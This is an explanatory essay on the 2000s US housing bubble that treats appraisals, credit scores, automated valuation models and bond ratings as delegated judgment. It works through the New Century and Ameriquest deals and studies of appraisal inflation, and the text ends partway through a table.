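# Automated valuation, credit scoring and the 2000s housing bubble as a case of delegated judgment

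## How a house valuation became a rated bond

House prices in the United States rose steeply in the early 2000s and then fell for more than five years. The standard measure, the Case-Shiller national index, is set to 100 in January 2000. It peaked at 184.61 in July 2006 and fell 27.4% to a low of 133.99 in February 2012 (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2026). Across twenty large cities, prices fell by 35.1%.

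The official index, from the Federal Housing Finance Agency, fell less. FHFA (2011) put prices in March 2011 at 19.8% below an April 2007 peak. The earlier end date explains part of the gap, but the data also differ. The agency's index uses mortgages acquired by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee securities backed by them. FHFA (2010) named this difference in data as a critical cause of the divergence from indexes that use county sale records. Most of the riskiest loans failed the two companies' standards, so the official figures largely omitted homes with those loans.

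Economists still argue about what drove the boom. In testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress set up to investigate the crash, some blamed the Federal Reserve's low interest rates and others blamed a large inflow of foreign savings. The change in lending is easier to document. Lenders made $190 billion of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit histories) in 2001 and $600 billion in 2006. The 2006 total was close to a quarter of all new mortgage lending, and lenders sold about three-quarters of it to investors as bonds.

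Each loan required a judgment about a house and another about a borrower, and the investors who put up the money made neither. They relied on delegated judgment, which means letting another person, a formula or an institution decide a question and acting on the answer without checking the reasons. Lenders delegated to an expert when they accepted an appraiser's opinion of a home's value. They delegated to a formula when they used a credit score or an automated valuation model (AVM), which is software that estimates a home's price from sales records and property data without anyone visiting it. Investors delegated to institutions when they relied on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to guarantee a bond, or on rating agencies to grade bonds that had no such guarantee. Much of this was sensible, because a pension fund that inspected several thousand houses before buying a bond would have spent more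 than the bond earned.

### One loan, from application to bond

*Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) analyzes a pool of 3,949 mortgages, worth $881 million, that New Century Financial, then the country's second-largest subprime lender, made in the second quarter of 2006. The average loan was $223,221. A hypothetical loan of $225,000, against a house that an appraiser values at $282,000, can illustrate the steps from valuation to bond. Judge Denise Cote described those steps in detail in *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. Nomura Holding America, Inc* (2015), after a trial over similar bonds.

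The borrower filled in a standard form listing income, employment, debts and assets. The lender used it to calculate the debt-to-income ratio (DTI), the borrower's monthly debt payments divided by monthly income, which averaged 42% in the New Century pool. Whether anyone checked the income depended on the type of loan. A "full documentation" loan required pay stubs and bank statements. For a "stated income" loan, the underwriter, the lender's employee who assessed the application, judged only whether the figure looked reasonable for the borrower's job. For some loans, the lender did not ask for an income at all. Among subprime loans in bond pools, the share with full documentation fell from 73% in 2000 to 58% in 2006.

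The lender then bought the borrower's FICO score, a number computed from credit bureau records that ranks borrowers by their likelihood of default. The New Century average was 626, and federal guidance treated scores of 660 or below as one sign of a subprime borrower. The score could determine the maximum loan and the maximum ratio of loan to house value. Underwriters also checked some of the credit history behind the score. Many wanted at least three credit accounts, and unexplained recent inquiries could point to debts that the borrower had not disclosed.

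The lender then needed a value for the house. An appraisal is a licensed person's written opinion of a home's market value, usually based on recent sales of similar homes nearby (comparable sales). Dividing the loan by the value gives the loan-to-value ratio (LTV), here 79.8%. Above 100%, the home is worth less than the debt. When a borrower was buying, lenders used the lower of the appraisal and the sale price, so a generous appraisal could not raise the value above the price. But 57% of the New Century loans refinanced an existing mortgage, so they had no sale price and the ratio depended on the appraisal alone.

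An appraisal was also easy to inflate. An appraiser could choose a comparable sale from a better neighbourhood or ignore a recent one that showed the market turning. Loan officers could tell appraisers the value they wanted, or offer a job to several and promise it to whoever reached that value. In a national survey in late 2006, 90% of participating appraisers reported some "uncomfortable pressure" to adjust their valuations. The lender, which earned its money when the loan closed, was the first to review the appraisal.

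If the $282,000 appraisal was 10% too high, the house was worth about $256,000 and the true LTV was 88%. If the appraisal was 20% too high, the house was worth $235,000 and the true LTV was 96%. Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the three main rating agencies, estimated that loans with LTVs between 80% and 90% were 1.5 times as likely to end in foreclosure as loans with LTVs below 80%, and that loans with LTVs between 95% and 100% were 4.5 times as likely.

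The lender applied its written guidelines to these numbers to decide whether to approve the loan. New Century's internet system, FastQual, took applications and pre-approved loans. Human underwriters could grant exceptions, usually by citing a compensating strength. For example, a low loan-to-value ratio could excuse a high debt-to-income ratio. An inflated appraisal could therefore overstate the collateral and also help a borrower pass the test of ability to pay.

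About half the New Century pool by value consisted of loans with a fixed rate for two years, an adjustable rate after that, and payments calculated as if the loan ran for forty years. Ashcraft and Schuermann worked out the payments on a $225,000 loan of this type. They start at $1,566 a month and, if market interest rates stay the same, reach about $2,070 in month 31. A borrower who began at a DTI of 40%, with no other debts, would then be at 53%. Ashcraft and Schuermann's explanation is that lenders made such loans because they expected borrowers to refinance before the payment rose. Refinancing requires a new valuation, so the approval also depended on an unwritten judgment about house prices two years ahead. If the example house had followed the national index from peak to trough, it would have been worth about $205,000, some $20,000 less than the original loan.

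New Century sold its loans to a subsidiary of Goldman Sachs. The details passed on in such a sale went into a spreadsheet called a loan tape, which had 50 to 80 fields per loan for items such as the FICO score, DTI and LTV. The tape included the result of the appraisal, but the appraiser's report, with its choice of comparables, stayed in the loan file. The buyer could still open the files, and the bank arranging a deal was supposed to investigate the loans and drop the bad ones. New Century also made 26 promises about the loans and had to buy back any that broke them. By August 2007 it had bought back one loan, with a balance of $184,956. It had filed for bankruptcy that April, which left it little means to buy back more. The FCIC's *The Mortgage Machine* quotes Patricia Lindsay, a former fraud specialist at the company, who told the commission that the meaning of a good loan had shifted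 from "one that pays" to "one that could be sold".

Goldman Sachs moved the loans into a trust named GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2, which issued bonds against them. These were private-label mortgage securities, meaning bonds that a bank or lender issues against a pool of mortgages without a guarantee from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. Instead of a guarantee, they had tranches, which are slices of the deal that take losses in a set order.

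| Part of the New Century deal | Rating (S&P) | Share of pool | Takes losses once they pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior tranches | AAA | 79.35% | 20.65% |
| Upper middle tranches | AA+ to A- | 14.10% | 6.55% |
| Lower middle tranches | BBB+ to BBB- | 3.45% | 3.10% |
| Junior tranches | BB+ and BB | 1.70% | 1.40% |
| First-loss slice | None | 1.40% | 0% |

Surplus interest from the borrowers absorbed some losses before any slice lost money, so the slices had somewhat more protection than the table shows. Even so, nearly four-fifths of a pool of subprime loans received the highest possible rating. Whether that was reasonable depended on the size of the losses and, above all, on how many loans would fail together.

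The deal's arranger paid Moody's and S&P to rate it. The agencies estimated losses with models that took the loan tape as input. Cote found that they had no access to the loan files and did nothing to verify the tape. The results were extremely sensitive to the tape, so if it made the loans look better than they were, the models calculated too thin a cushion. Moody's and S&P gave matching ratings to every rated tranche of the New Century deal. Because both started from the same unverified figures, their agreement was no evidence that the figures were right, though an investor might have taken it as one expert confirming another.

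Investors such as the Ohio Police & Fire Pension Fund, whose public accounts Ashcraft and Schuermann examined, bought these bonds. The fund left its bond buying to outside managers, who could buy only bonds rated BBB- or better at purchase and had to keep an average rating of A or higher. It judged the managers partly by whether they beat a market index with less than 1% of its weight in private-label mortgage bonds. These bonds paid more than corporate bonds with the same rating, so buying them was a simple way to beat the index within the rules. The fund's apparent holdings of them rose from $245 million to $740 million in 2006. After the managers' fees, the whole strategy earned the fund about $2.1 million more than the index would have.

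Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also bought bonds, paying a little over $2 billion for the seven in the Nomura case. FHFA sued on their behalf in 2011. Its experts reviewed the appraisals and underwriting for a sample of the loans, which nobody had done properly at the time of sale. In 2015, some eight to ten years after the sales, Cote ruled that the bond documents had misdescribed the mortgages, and called the scale of the falsity "enormous" even on a conservative measure.

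The New Century deal deteriorated much sooner, and in July 2007 the agencies included its junior tranches in a mass downgrade. Using data through August, Ashcraft and Schuermann projected lifetime losses of 8.58% of the pool, rising to about 17% if borrowers could no longer refinance. Without counting surplus interest, an 8.58% loss would wipe out every tranche rated BBB+ or lower. A 17% loss would reach the AA+ tranche.

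### Independent and correlated errors

A bond buyer could accept that appraisals, credit scores and incomes were often wrong and still feel safe, expecting the high valuations in a pool of thousands of loans to offset the low ones. Errors offset each other less when they are correlated, which happens when the estimates share a model, data, an assumption or an incentive.

Suppose that each of N valuations has a typical error (a standard deviation) of σ, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of the average adds up N terms of σ² and N(N−1) terms of ρσ², all divided by N². The square root of that is the typical error of the average:

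sd = σ·√(1/N + (1−1/N)ρ)

Suppose 1,000 valuations each have a typical error of 10%. If the errors are independent, their correlation ρ is 0 and the average valuation is off by about 0.3%. If ρ is 0.3, the average is off by about 5.5%, roughly seventeen times as much. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, but even a ρ of 0.01 raises the error of the average to about 1%.

Adding loans does not reduce the error much. As N grows, the 1/N terms vanish and the error settles at σ√ρ, which is 5.5% here. It would still be about 5.5% across all 3,949 loans in the New Century pool, while independent errors would have averaged out to 0.16%. With a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 valuations estimate the average no more precisely than three or four independent ones would. The same arithmetic applies to defaults, so loans that fail together can exhaust a cushion that would withstand scattered failures.

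The formula favors lenders by assuming that valuation errors fall on both sides of the true value. But loan officers pressed for higher valuations, and if their pressure raises every valuation by 5%, the average is 5% too high however many loans the pool holds.

A single accuracy figure is not enough to judge whether delegating a decision was safe. A valuation method with a typical error of 10% might be harmless when one lender uses it and dangerous when a national market is based on it, because the risk also depends on who else relies on the same judgment and whether they would all be wrong in the same places.

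Relying on a model can also create a feedback loop, in which the model's output changes the prices or behaviour that it later takes as input. A house that sells at a price supported by an inflated appraisal becomes a comparable sale for the house next door. Ashcraft and Schuermann describe something close to this in the ratings. Lenders could exploit the agencies' models because the historical data behind those models showed only a weak link between aggressive lending and losses.

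Finally, someone could usually overrule the judgment. Underwriters could grant exceptions to the guidelines, and arrangers could remove loans from a pool. Assessing any of these judgments therefore means asking how accurate it was, who else relied on it, whether their reliance changed what it measured, who could overrule it, and whether they used that power to stop bad loans or to let them through.

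## Lending on computer valuations before 2008

An appraisal cost a few hundred dollars and delayed the loan while an appraiser went to the house, whereas an automated valuation model (AVM) gave a value in seconds. AVM developers took their methods from statistics and from appraisers, and most products combined two or more methods.

### How the software reaches a price

One method follows the same house through time. A house that sold for $200,000 in 1999 and for $260,000 in 2003 rose by 30%, and because it is the same house, its size and its street drop out of the comparison. The software collects thousands of such pairs in an area and fits the equation

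ln(P₂/P₁) = b(t₂) − b(t₁) + error

where P₁ and P₂ are the two sale prices and b(t) is the level of the local market at date t, in logarithms. The fitted values of b give a price index, which is why statisticians call the method repeat-sales indexing. If a house last sold for $240,000 when the index stood at 120, and the index now stands at 150, the estimate is $240,000 × 150/120, or $300,000. The method fails when the house has changed since its last sale, or when its street has not moved with the rest of the area.

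Regression on property features, also called a hedonic model, does not need an earlier sale of the same house. The software uses recent sales in an area to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the price. Suppose it finds a base of $80,000 for the neighbourhood, plus $110 for each square foot and $15,000 for each bathroom, minus $500 for each year of age. It would then value a 20-year-old house with 1,800 square feet and two bathrooms at $298,000.

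The software can also imitate an appraiser by searching for comparable sales and adjusting their prices. If a similar house nearby has 100 more square feet and sold last month for $313,000, the software subtracts $11,000 for the extra space to get $302,000. It does the same for other comparables and averages the results.

An AVM that uses all three methods gives more weight to the ones that have been more reliable in the area. Here the three values lie within about 1% of each other, but they all come from the same local sales. If buyers overpaid in those sales, all three values are too high.

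Many vendors attached a confidence score to each value. In *Metrics Matter* (2005), Gordon, Freddie Mac's director of collateral modeling, called the forecast standard deviation the best measure of accuracy. This is the typical percentage gap between the AVM's value and the later sale price. If a house is valued at $300,000 and the figure is 10%, the house has roughly a two-in-three chance of selling for between $270,000 and $330,000, and a 95% chance of selling for between $240,000 and $360,000.

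Sale prices below the valuation matter more to a lender than those above it. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one house in six will sell for less than $270,000, and a loan for 90% of the valuation would exceed the price of those houses from the first day. The average shortfall across all such loans, including the majority with none, is about $2,500. Gordon recommended the forecast standard deviation because it allows calculations like this one. Freddie Mac's AVM, Home Value Explorer, gave its "high" confidence score to values with a forecast standard deviation of 13% or less and its "low" score to those above 20%. At 20%, the chance that a $270,000 loan exceeds the price is about 31%.

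Other vendors' scores were harder to use. Some came as letters or as numbers up to 100, and some reflected only the number of nearby sales or the spread of local prices. Some vendors quoted a standard deviation that measured how well the equation fitted the data used to build it, which is a poor guide to its accuracy on houses outside that data. Gordon advised lenders to test a model on sales so recent that they had not yet reached the public records. About 68% of the sale prices should fall within one stated standard deviation of the AVM's value, and about 90% within 1.65.

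Some vendors ran such tests constantly. In October 2006, an executive at First American, one of the largest, told the real estate news service Inman News that every night the company hid the prices of about 12,000 recent sales from its four models and compared their estimates with the actual prices. Its staff adjusted the models monthly, trying to get as many values as possible within 10% of the sale price and to eliminate overvaluations of 25% or more.

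That kind of tuning does not remove every error. An AVM has no information about a leaking roof, and in a few states the public records do not show sale prices. Mark Fleming, chief economist of the valuation company CoreLogic, told Inman News that AVMs tend to overvalue cheap houses, which more often have hidden defects, and to undervalue expensive ones. In a pool made up mostly of cheap houses, those errors would tend to be overvaluations.

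### A bond built on insured valuations

Lenders first used AVMs mainly to check others' work. That began to change in 2003 because insurers became willing to cover the accuracy of the estimates. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Insurance Feature Makes Automated Valuations Viable Option for Broader Mortgage Deployment* gave the example of Flagstar Bank, which had started using an insured valuation called Eagle Cert to supplement appraisals on first and second mortgages.

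The insurance gave lenders recourse when an AVM value was wrong. Without it they had little beyond the vendor's contract, whereas they could at least pursue the appraiser over a bad appraisal. But a policy on the accuracy of an estimate covers errors in the value on the valuation date, not losses from a later fall in the market. The insurer also took on the risk of correlated error, since a model that overvalued one suburb would lead to claims from the whole suburb at once.

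In October 2003 the subprime lender Ameriquest Mortgage issued a bond, Series 2003-IA1, backed entirely by loans on homes valued with insured AVMs. A Moody's analyst called it the first mortgage security "100 percent backed by insured AVM", according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Ameriquest Logs First MBS Deal Backed Exclusively by Insured Automated Valuation Model* (2003). The loans were fixed-rate subprime mortgages, and Moody's gave the senior tranches its top rating, Aaa. Two weeks later the same publisher suggested, in *1st Insured AVM-Backed MBS Marks a Big Step for Valuation* (2003), that the deal might be a major advance for AVMs on Wall Street.

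The deal's contract, Ameriquest Mortgage Securities' *Pooling and Servicing Agreement* (2003), puts the pool at $399,999,276. Six senior classes totaled $337 million, and four mezzanine classes, which took losses first, totaled $63 million. This gave senior investors a cushion of 15.75%, plus any surplus interest from borrowers. The bonds added up to almost exactly the value of the loans, so at the start the deal had no slice like the unrated 1.4% at the bottom of the New Century deal, and surplus interest was the only protection for the lowest mezzanine class.

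The contract's definition of "Value" matters more than the tranches. For a purchase, value was the lower of the appraisal and the price, as was usual, and the contract did not allow an AVM. For a refinancing, value could come from an appraisal or, if Ameriquest's guidelines permitted, from "an insured automated valuation model". A pool valued wholly by AVMs must therefore have consisted of refinancings. These loans had no sale price to compare with the AVM's figure, so that figure was the only evidence of each house's value.

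In April 2005, Inside Mortgage Finance's *Automated Valuation Model Vendors Seek Enhancement Boost for Insured Products* reported that some AVM vendors were asking rating agencies to accept less loss protection on deals with insured AVM values. The agencies were unsure about the request. On a deal the size of Ameriquest's, each percentage point of protection the agencies gave up would turn $4 million of mezzanine bonds into senior ones, on which the issuer pays less interest. The vendors could argue that insurance removes part of the valuation risk, so the tranches need not cover it as well. But loss protection exists mainly for periods when many borrowers default and house prices are falling, and insuring the accuracy of the original estimate does little to cover the losses that follow.

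It is unclear how Series 2003-IA1 performed. The trust's annual report for 2003, Ameriquest Mortgage Securities' *Form 10-K*, lists the classes and 11 registered holders but contains no figures on losses. National Mortgage News' *Ameriquest Subprime MBS Classes Downgraded* reported that Moody's later downgraded four junior classes from two other 2003 Ameriquest deals, cutting two of the classes to Caa1 and one to Ca, near the bottom of its scale. The rating agency Fitch downgraded five classes across 44 Ameriquest deals, upgraded 18 and left nearly 300 unchanged. Neither agency downgraded any class of Series 2003-IA1 in these rounds.

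Even a clean record would be weak evidence that the valuations were accurate. National house prices rose for almost three more years after the deal closed, and in that time a struggling borrower could usually sell or refinance for more than the debt. A valuation that was 10% too high in 2003 might therefore never have caused a loss.

Ameriquest, which used AVMs, settled with the states over its lending practices in January 2006. The settlement text published by the Alaska Department of Law defines an appraisal as the work of a licensed or certified appraiser and expressly excludes AVM reports.

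### How many loans relied on an AVM

No reliable figure exists for the share of boom-era mortgages that lenders made based on an AVM alone. The available evidence suggests that lenders commonly used AVMs in secondary roles, but much more rarely as the sole valuation for a first mortgage.

In October 2004 S&P's analysts found that use of automated valuation models (AVMs) was growing slowly in an industry slow to adopt new technology, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *New Information Leads to More Use of AVMs* (2004). They expected much wider acceptance within a few years because enough data on reliability had accumulated. By April 2006 AVMs were gaining popularity with lenders and with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Inman News listed the uses that year as prequalifying borrowers, underwriting loans, checking quality, and valuing loan portfolios and mortgage bonds. Gordon described lenders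 using AVMs as a screen in home-equity lending, where loans are smaller and a full appraisal takes up more of the profit.

First American told Inman News that it had supplied more than 250 million automated valuations in about three years. That is more than the number of homes in the country, so most of the valuations cannot have led to a new mortgage. A lender checking its existing loans might value the same house every few months. Terry Hanning, an appraiser in Michigan, guessed that automated valuations had taken the easiest 20% or 30% of appraisal work in his own market.

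The closest available figures for the share of loans made on computer valuations date from after the crash. In July 2011 testimony, *Residential Appraisals*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal activities for Congress, reported data it had collected from the five largest lenders. They had obtained appraisals for about 90% of the first mortgages they made in 2009 and 2010, and for 98% of loans to buy a home. When they had no appraisal, they generally checked the price or loan amount against an AVM. These figures may not hold for 2005, because by 2009 the private-label market, which had set its own rules, had disappeared. Most loans then went to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration, a government mortgage insurer, all of which required an appraisal in most cases. The figures also leave out second mortgages.

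Federal law left room for AVMs by exempting many mortgages from appraisal. Federally regulated lenders did not need an appraisal for a loan of $250,000 or less, and GAO found that more than 70% of the mortgages made from 2006 through 2009 were within that limit. Lenders may still have had some of these homes appraised, so the percentage does not measure how many loans were made without an appraisal.

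By May 2005, greater use of AVMs had drawn scrutiny from the Federal Reserve and four other agencies, along with missing income documents, higher LTVs and lower credit scores. Their *Credit-Risk Management Guidance for Home-Equity Lending* told institutions to test their AVMs against actual sales, for the areas and property types where they used them, and to understand what the confidence scores meant.

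It also warned against "value shopping", in which a lender runs several models and keeps the highest valuation. Lenders could do this even though they could not pressure a model as they could an appraiser. If three unbiased models each have a typical error of 10% and their errors are independent, the highest of the three will be about 8.5% too high on average. If the models share data, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the highest will still be about 6% too high on average.

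The guidance was sensible, but it covered only home-equity lending by banks, savings institutions and credit unions, so independent mortgage companies like Ameriquest fell outside it. American Banker's *Did Guidance On Alternative Appraisals Leave You Seeking Guidance?*, a column that defended AVMs, reported that many lenders had begun to re-examine their home-equity practices in response. The guidance is still in force. The Federal Reserve edited the attachment to its covering letter, *Interagency Credit Risk Management Guidance for Home Equity Lending* (2005), in June 2026 to remove references to reputational risk.

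### Market price and sustainable value

An AVM could pass every test in the guidance and still give a lender no protection against a bubble. Suppose the software correctly values a house at $300,000, its market price that week, and the lender advances $270,000, an LTV of 90%. If prices then fall by 30%, the house is worth $210,000, the LTV is about 129%, and the owner owes $60,000 more than the house would sell for.

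The loss comes from the difference between a house's market price and its sustainable value, which is the price it could hold once unusually easy credit or speculative buying had ended. The lender needs to know the sustainable value, because the loan may run for years and the house matters most when the borrower stops paying. But the software estimates the market price, because every sale supplies one to learn from and test against, while nobody records sustainable values. First American's nightly tests would therefore have pushed its models to match bubble prices as closely as any others.

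The average shortfall from ordinary valuation error is $2,500, far less than the $60,000 gap from a 30% fall in home values. The 2005 guidance addressed the risk of a fall in a separate passage on portfolios, which encouraged institutions with concentrated or higher-risk holdings to run stress tests that combined falling home values with changes in interest rates.

Appraisals, like AVMs, estimate the current market price, and few people in 2005 could have said with confidence what a house in Phoenix would be worth in 2009. A lender who wanted to allow for a fall in prices could set a lower maximum LTV or mark the valuation down. When Fitch rated mortgage bonds, it had been cutting AVM and other limited valuations by 10% to 15% in about two dozen regions that it considered soft or weak. On the example loan, that cut would have raised the LTV from 90% to between 100% and 106%.

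Fitch announced the end of that policy in June 2006, Inman News reported. Its researchers had concluded that the sales data behind AVMs were no longer badly out of date, and that prices do not drop sharply within a few weeks, so recent comparable sales were unlikely to inflate a valuation even in a soft market. This was a reasonable view of whether AVMs lagged the market, but it did not address where prices were heading, and the national index peaked the next month.

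### From valuation to sale price and back

Valuation errors and sale prices can quickly push each other up. For example, a buyer has about $30,000 in cash and wants a house that has been worth $300,000. If the house is valued at $300,000 and the lender will lend up to 90% of the valuation, the buyer can borrow $270,000 and would need $45,000 in cash to bid $315,000. If the valuation is 5% too high, at $315,000, the buyer can borrow $283,500 and needs only $31,500 in cash for the same bid. The house can now sell for $315,000, and the next valuation nearby starts from that price and adds another 5% error.

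If a house is overvalued by a fraction e in each round, and a share s of that overvaluation passes into the sale price, the price grows by a factor of (1 + s·e)ⁿ after n rounds. With an overvaluation of 5%, a house that starts at $300,000 would sell for $300,000 × (1 + 0.05s)ⁿ.

| Round | Full pass-through | Half pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $315,000 | $307,500 |
| 2 | $330,750 | $315,188 |
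| 3 | $347,288 | $323,067 |
| 4 | $364,652 | $331,144 |
| Total rise | About 22% | About 10% |

The 5% error and the pass-through shares are illustrative, but shopping among three correlated models would produce a 6% error, which is larger.

Because of the loop, a lender that tested its AVM against recent sales, as the regulators asked, would also have underestimated the model's error. With full pass-through, the house valued at $315,000 sells for $315,000 and the measured error is zero. With half, it sells for $307,500 and the model appears to be about 2.4% too high, less than half the true 5%.

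Several things weaken the loop. Many sales involve cash buyers or sound valuations, and an AVM that averages dozens of comparables dilutes the inflated ones. The buyer must also be willing to pay more and pass the income test, though lenders that accepted stated incomes had weakened that test. A refinancing produces no sale price, so loans like those in the Ameriquest pool could feed the loop only if borrowers spent the money on other houses. Since lenders appear to have used appraisals for most purchase loans, overvaluation by appraisers probably drove the loop more than overvaluation by software.

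Deliberate fraud could also distort automated valuations. Mark Cannon, a Florida appraiser who worked on mortgage fraud cases, described investors who bought condominiums in bulk and sold them to themselves, relatives and friends at 25% to 30% above the market price. Valuation software treated these as ordinary sales. Cannon's firm pulled the deed for every comparable sale and checked whether the buyer and seller were related. Some lenders kept a person involved. A hybrid product from the credit bureau TransUnion let an appraiser choose among the comparable sales and adjust the model's value by up to 15%, or by more with documents and a second review.

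The methods themselves also have limits. A regression treats the link between features and price as fixed until someone re-estimates it. In a downturn the link shifts, because buyers may stop paying extra for a third bathroom or a distant suburb well before the model's coefficients reflect it. Sellers also refuse to cut their prices, so fewer houses sell and there is less new data for updating the model when it is most needed. A person can look at pending sales and talk to local agents, which is a good reason to keep human inspection. More flexible models and frequent re-estimation, like First American's monthly adjustments, also reduce this problem.

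Neither remedy makes valuations account for the housing cycle. Appraisers and AVMs both value one property at one date, while economists assess the state of the market separately. A single valuation or confidence score cannot show how far the houses in a mortgage pool will fall in value together.

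## Appraisers compared with valuation models

Appraisers and AVMs both estimate a home's value, so one can be used to check the other. The people arranging a loan could pressure the appraiser, but they could not influence a model that economists ran years later. Several economists have therefore compared appraisals with model estimates to measure how far appraisers overvalued the homes behind private-label mortgage bonds.

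### The same homes valued twice

The largest comparison covers 5.93 million first mortgages that lenders made between 2001 and 2007 and sold into private-label residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS). *Collateral Misreporting in the RMBS Market* (Kruger and Maturana, 2018) compares each appraisal with an AVM value for the same home. The vendor Collateral Analytics calculated the AVM values afterwards, using only data available when the lender made the loan.

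For each loan, they divided the gap between the appraisal and the AVM value by the average of the two. Dividing by the AVM value instead would make appraisals look too high even if neither method was biased. If one house has an appraisal of $300,000 and an AVM value of $250,000, and a second house has the reverse, dividing by the AVM value gives gaps of +20% and −16.7%, which average +1.7%. Dividing by the average gives +18.2% and −18.2%, which cancel out.

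Without bias, the average gap between appraisals and model valuations should be about zero, and appraisals should be higher half the time. But the average was 4.69%, and appraisals were higher in 59.7% of cases. The gap was wider for refinancings (5.36%) than for purchases (3.62%). Nineteen of the 20 largest lenders had average gaps of at least 3.9% on refinancings and 2.5% on purchases, so a few bad lenders do not explain the overall gap.

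The gap on a single loan was usually much larger, with a standard deviation of 23.2%, though most of that scatter averages out in a large pool. Kruger and Maturana also recalculated the LTVs with the AVM values. These are the results for refinancings:

| | LTV as reported | LTV on AVM value |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 72.9% | 79.3% |
| Share of loans above 80% | 21.2% | 45.4% |
| Share above 90% | 4.9% | 26.0% |
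| Share above 100% | Almost none | 14.2% |

Adding second mortgages on the same homes raises the share above 100% to 17% for refinancings and 25% for purchases.

The bottom rows of the table overstate the problem because errors in the AVM also push loans past 100% LTV. For example, a refinancing with a reported LTV of 80% passes 100% if the AVM value is more than 20% below the appraisal. If the gaps followed a bell curve with the spread found for refinancings (24.3%), about 18% of such loans would pass 100% with no bias, and about 24% with the measured bias. Much of the 14% may therefore be noise, and the averages are safer evidence.

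The investors' records understate the gap on purchase loans because they often gave the sale price in place of a higher appraisal. On matched purchase loans from New Century, the average gap was 4.0% using the investors' records and 6.1% using the lender's own. However, Kruger and Maturana dropped AVM values that equaled the appraisal, about a tenth of the total, because they considered such matches implausible. Keeping them would lower the purchase gap from 3.6% to 2.8% and leave the refinancing gap unchanged.

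### Appraisals that matched the price

Appraisers had an incentive to value homes high, because the lender or broker who hired them lost the loan if the value came in too low. *Competition and Appraisal Inflation* (Conklin, Coulson, Diop and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual process for a purchase. The loan officer picked an appraiser, typically from a list of favorites, and sent the order with the signed sales agreement, so the appraiser knew the price to reach. Appraisers who often came in low could be dropped from the list. In the paper's data, appraisals matched the price more often in cities where more appraisers competed for work.

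Between 2000 and 2007, eleven thousand appraisers signed a petition about pressure from lenders. In November 2007 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, alleged in a lawsuit that the lender Washington Mutual had threatened to take its business away from eAppraiseIT, the company that managed its appraisals. According to *Collateral Valuation and Borrower Financial Constraints* (Agarwal, Ben-David and Yao, 2013), eAppraiseIT gave in, drew up a list of "proven accepted" appraisers and assigned work only to them.

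In New Century's internal records on 307,000 purchase loans, Kruger and Maturana found that the appraisal was at or above the purchase price 98.2% of the time and exactly equal to it 45.2% of the time. Honest estimates would fall below the price about as often as above it. Lenders used the lower of the appraisal and the price, so an appraiser gained nothing by going far above the price but could stop the sale by going below it.

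An appraiser could defend an appraisal that matched the contract price, since a price agreed between strangers is good evidence of value. Professional standards require appraisers to analyze that price, but guidance on those standards says the price "must not become a target". Lenders order appraisals to guard against buyers who overpay, and an appraisal that repeats the price gives them no second opinion.

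Whether these buyers overpaid is harder to establish. Among New Century purchases where the appraisal equaled the price, both were on average 5.8% above the AVM value. Either the buyers paid too much, or the AVM missed something that made the houses worth more. Some prices were artificial because buyers and sellers colluded to raise them so that the buyer could borrow more.

Refinancings have no sale price, but there is often a target value for the appraisal. A homeowner who wants to borrow $80,000 at an LTV of 80% needs an appraisal of $100,000. Kruger and Maturana found that 45.2% of refinancings had an LTV that was an exact multiple of 5%, such as 75%, 80% or 85%. The share was 49.2% when the owner was taking out cash and 34.6% otherwise. Some of this clustering does not come from appraisers aiming for a target, since a borrower can set the loan amount after seeing the appraisal.

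An appraiser can misdescribe comparable sales as well as choose favorable ones. Suppose an appraiser records a 1,800-square-foot house that sold for $300,000 as having 1,700 square feet. If the appraiser adjusts for size at $110 a square foot, a larger house next door will look worth $11,000 more than it should. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* presents evidence of this practice from appraisers who described the same comparable sale differently in different reports. Some appeared to understate the comparable's features when the contract price of the house they were valuing was above the AVM estimate.

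The bias also varied among appraisers. At New Century, the middle half of appraisers had average gaps between 1.5% and 8.1%, and those with large gaps in the past tended to have large gaps later, which random error would not explain. A lender that compared its appraisers with an AVM could have identified the most biased ones.

### Noise, rejected loans and intent

In an earlier attempt to count inflated appraisals, *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, Griffin and Maturana (2016) found that 45% of appraisals exceeded the AVM value by more than 5%, and 18% exceeded it by more than 20%. They concluded that about 48% of loans had at least one of three problems: an overstated appraisal, an unreported second mortgage, or an investor who claimed to live in the home. Those loans were 51% more likely to become delinquent.

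Economists at two Federal Reserve banks had objected to the appraisal measure when an early draft with a 10% threshold appeared in 2013. In the Atlanta Fed's *Misrepresentation, or a Failure in Due Diligence?* (2013), Paul Willen and two colleagues compared the two valuations to two people guessing how many jelly beans are in a jar, who will disagree even if both are honest.

A rough calculation supports the objection. With the 23.2% spread that Kruger and Maturana measured, a bell curve centered on zero would put about 42% of appraisals more than 5% above the AVM value and about 22% more than 20% above it. Real gaps probably bunch more closely around zero, so noise alone would produce somewhat fewer appraisals that far above the AVM value. The counts of 45% and 18% are still close enough to these figures that they are weak evidence of how many appraisers inflated their values. The 48% figure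 has the same weakness because it includes the appraisal measure.

Random error cannot explain why appraisals were higher than the model estimates 60% of the time, since honest mistakes should fall equally on both sides. Selection might explain it. Demiroglu and James (2016), in *Indicators of Collateral Misreporting*, pointed out that when an appraisal comes in low, lenders reject the loan or borrowers withdraw. The loans that are made then have appraisals that are too high on average, even if every appraiser was honest.

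Kruger and Maturana tested this idea with a simulation based on Demiroglu and James's own method. They assumed unbiased appraisals and AVM values with random errors. A loan always closed if its appraisal was at or above the home's true value, and its chance of closing fell steadily the further the appraisal was below it. They set the rate of lost loans to match the share of applications that lenders reported denying because of the collateral.

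| | Actual average gap | Gap from selection alone | Share of applications lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinancings | 5.36% | 0.57% | 2.5% |
| Purchases | 3.62% | 0.27% | 1.7% |

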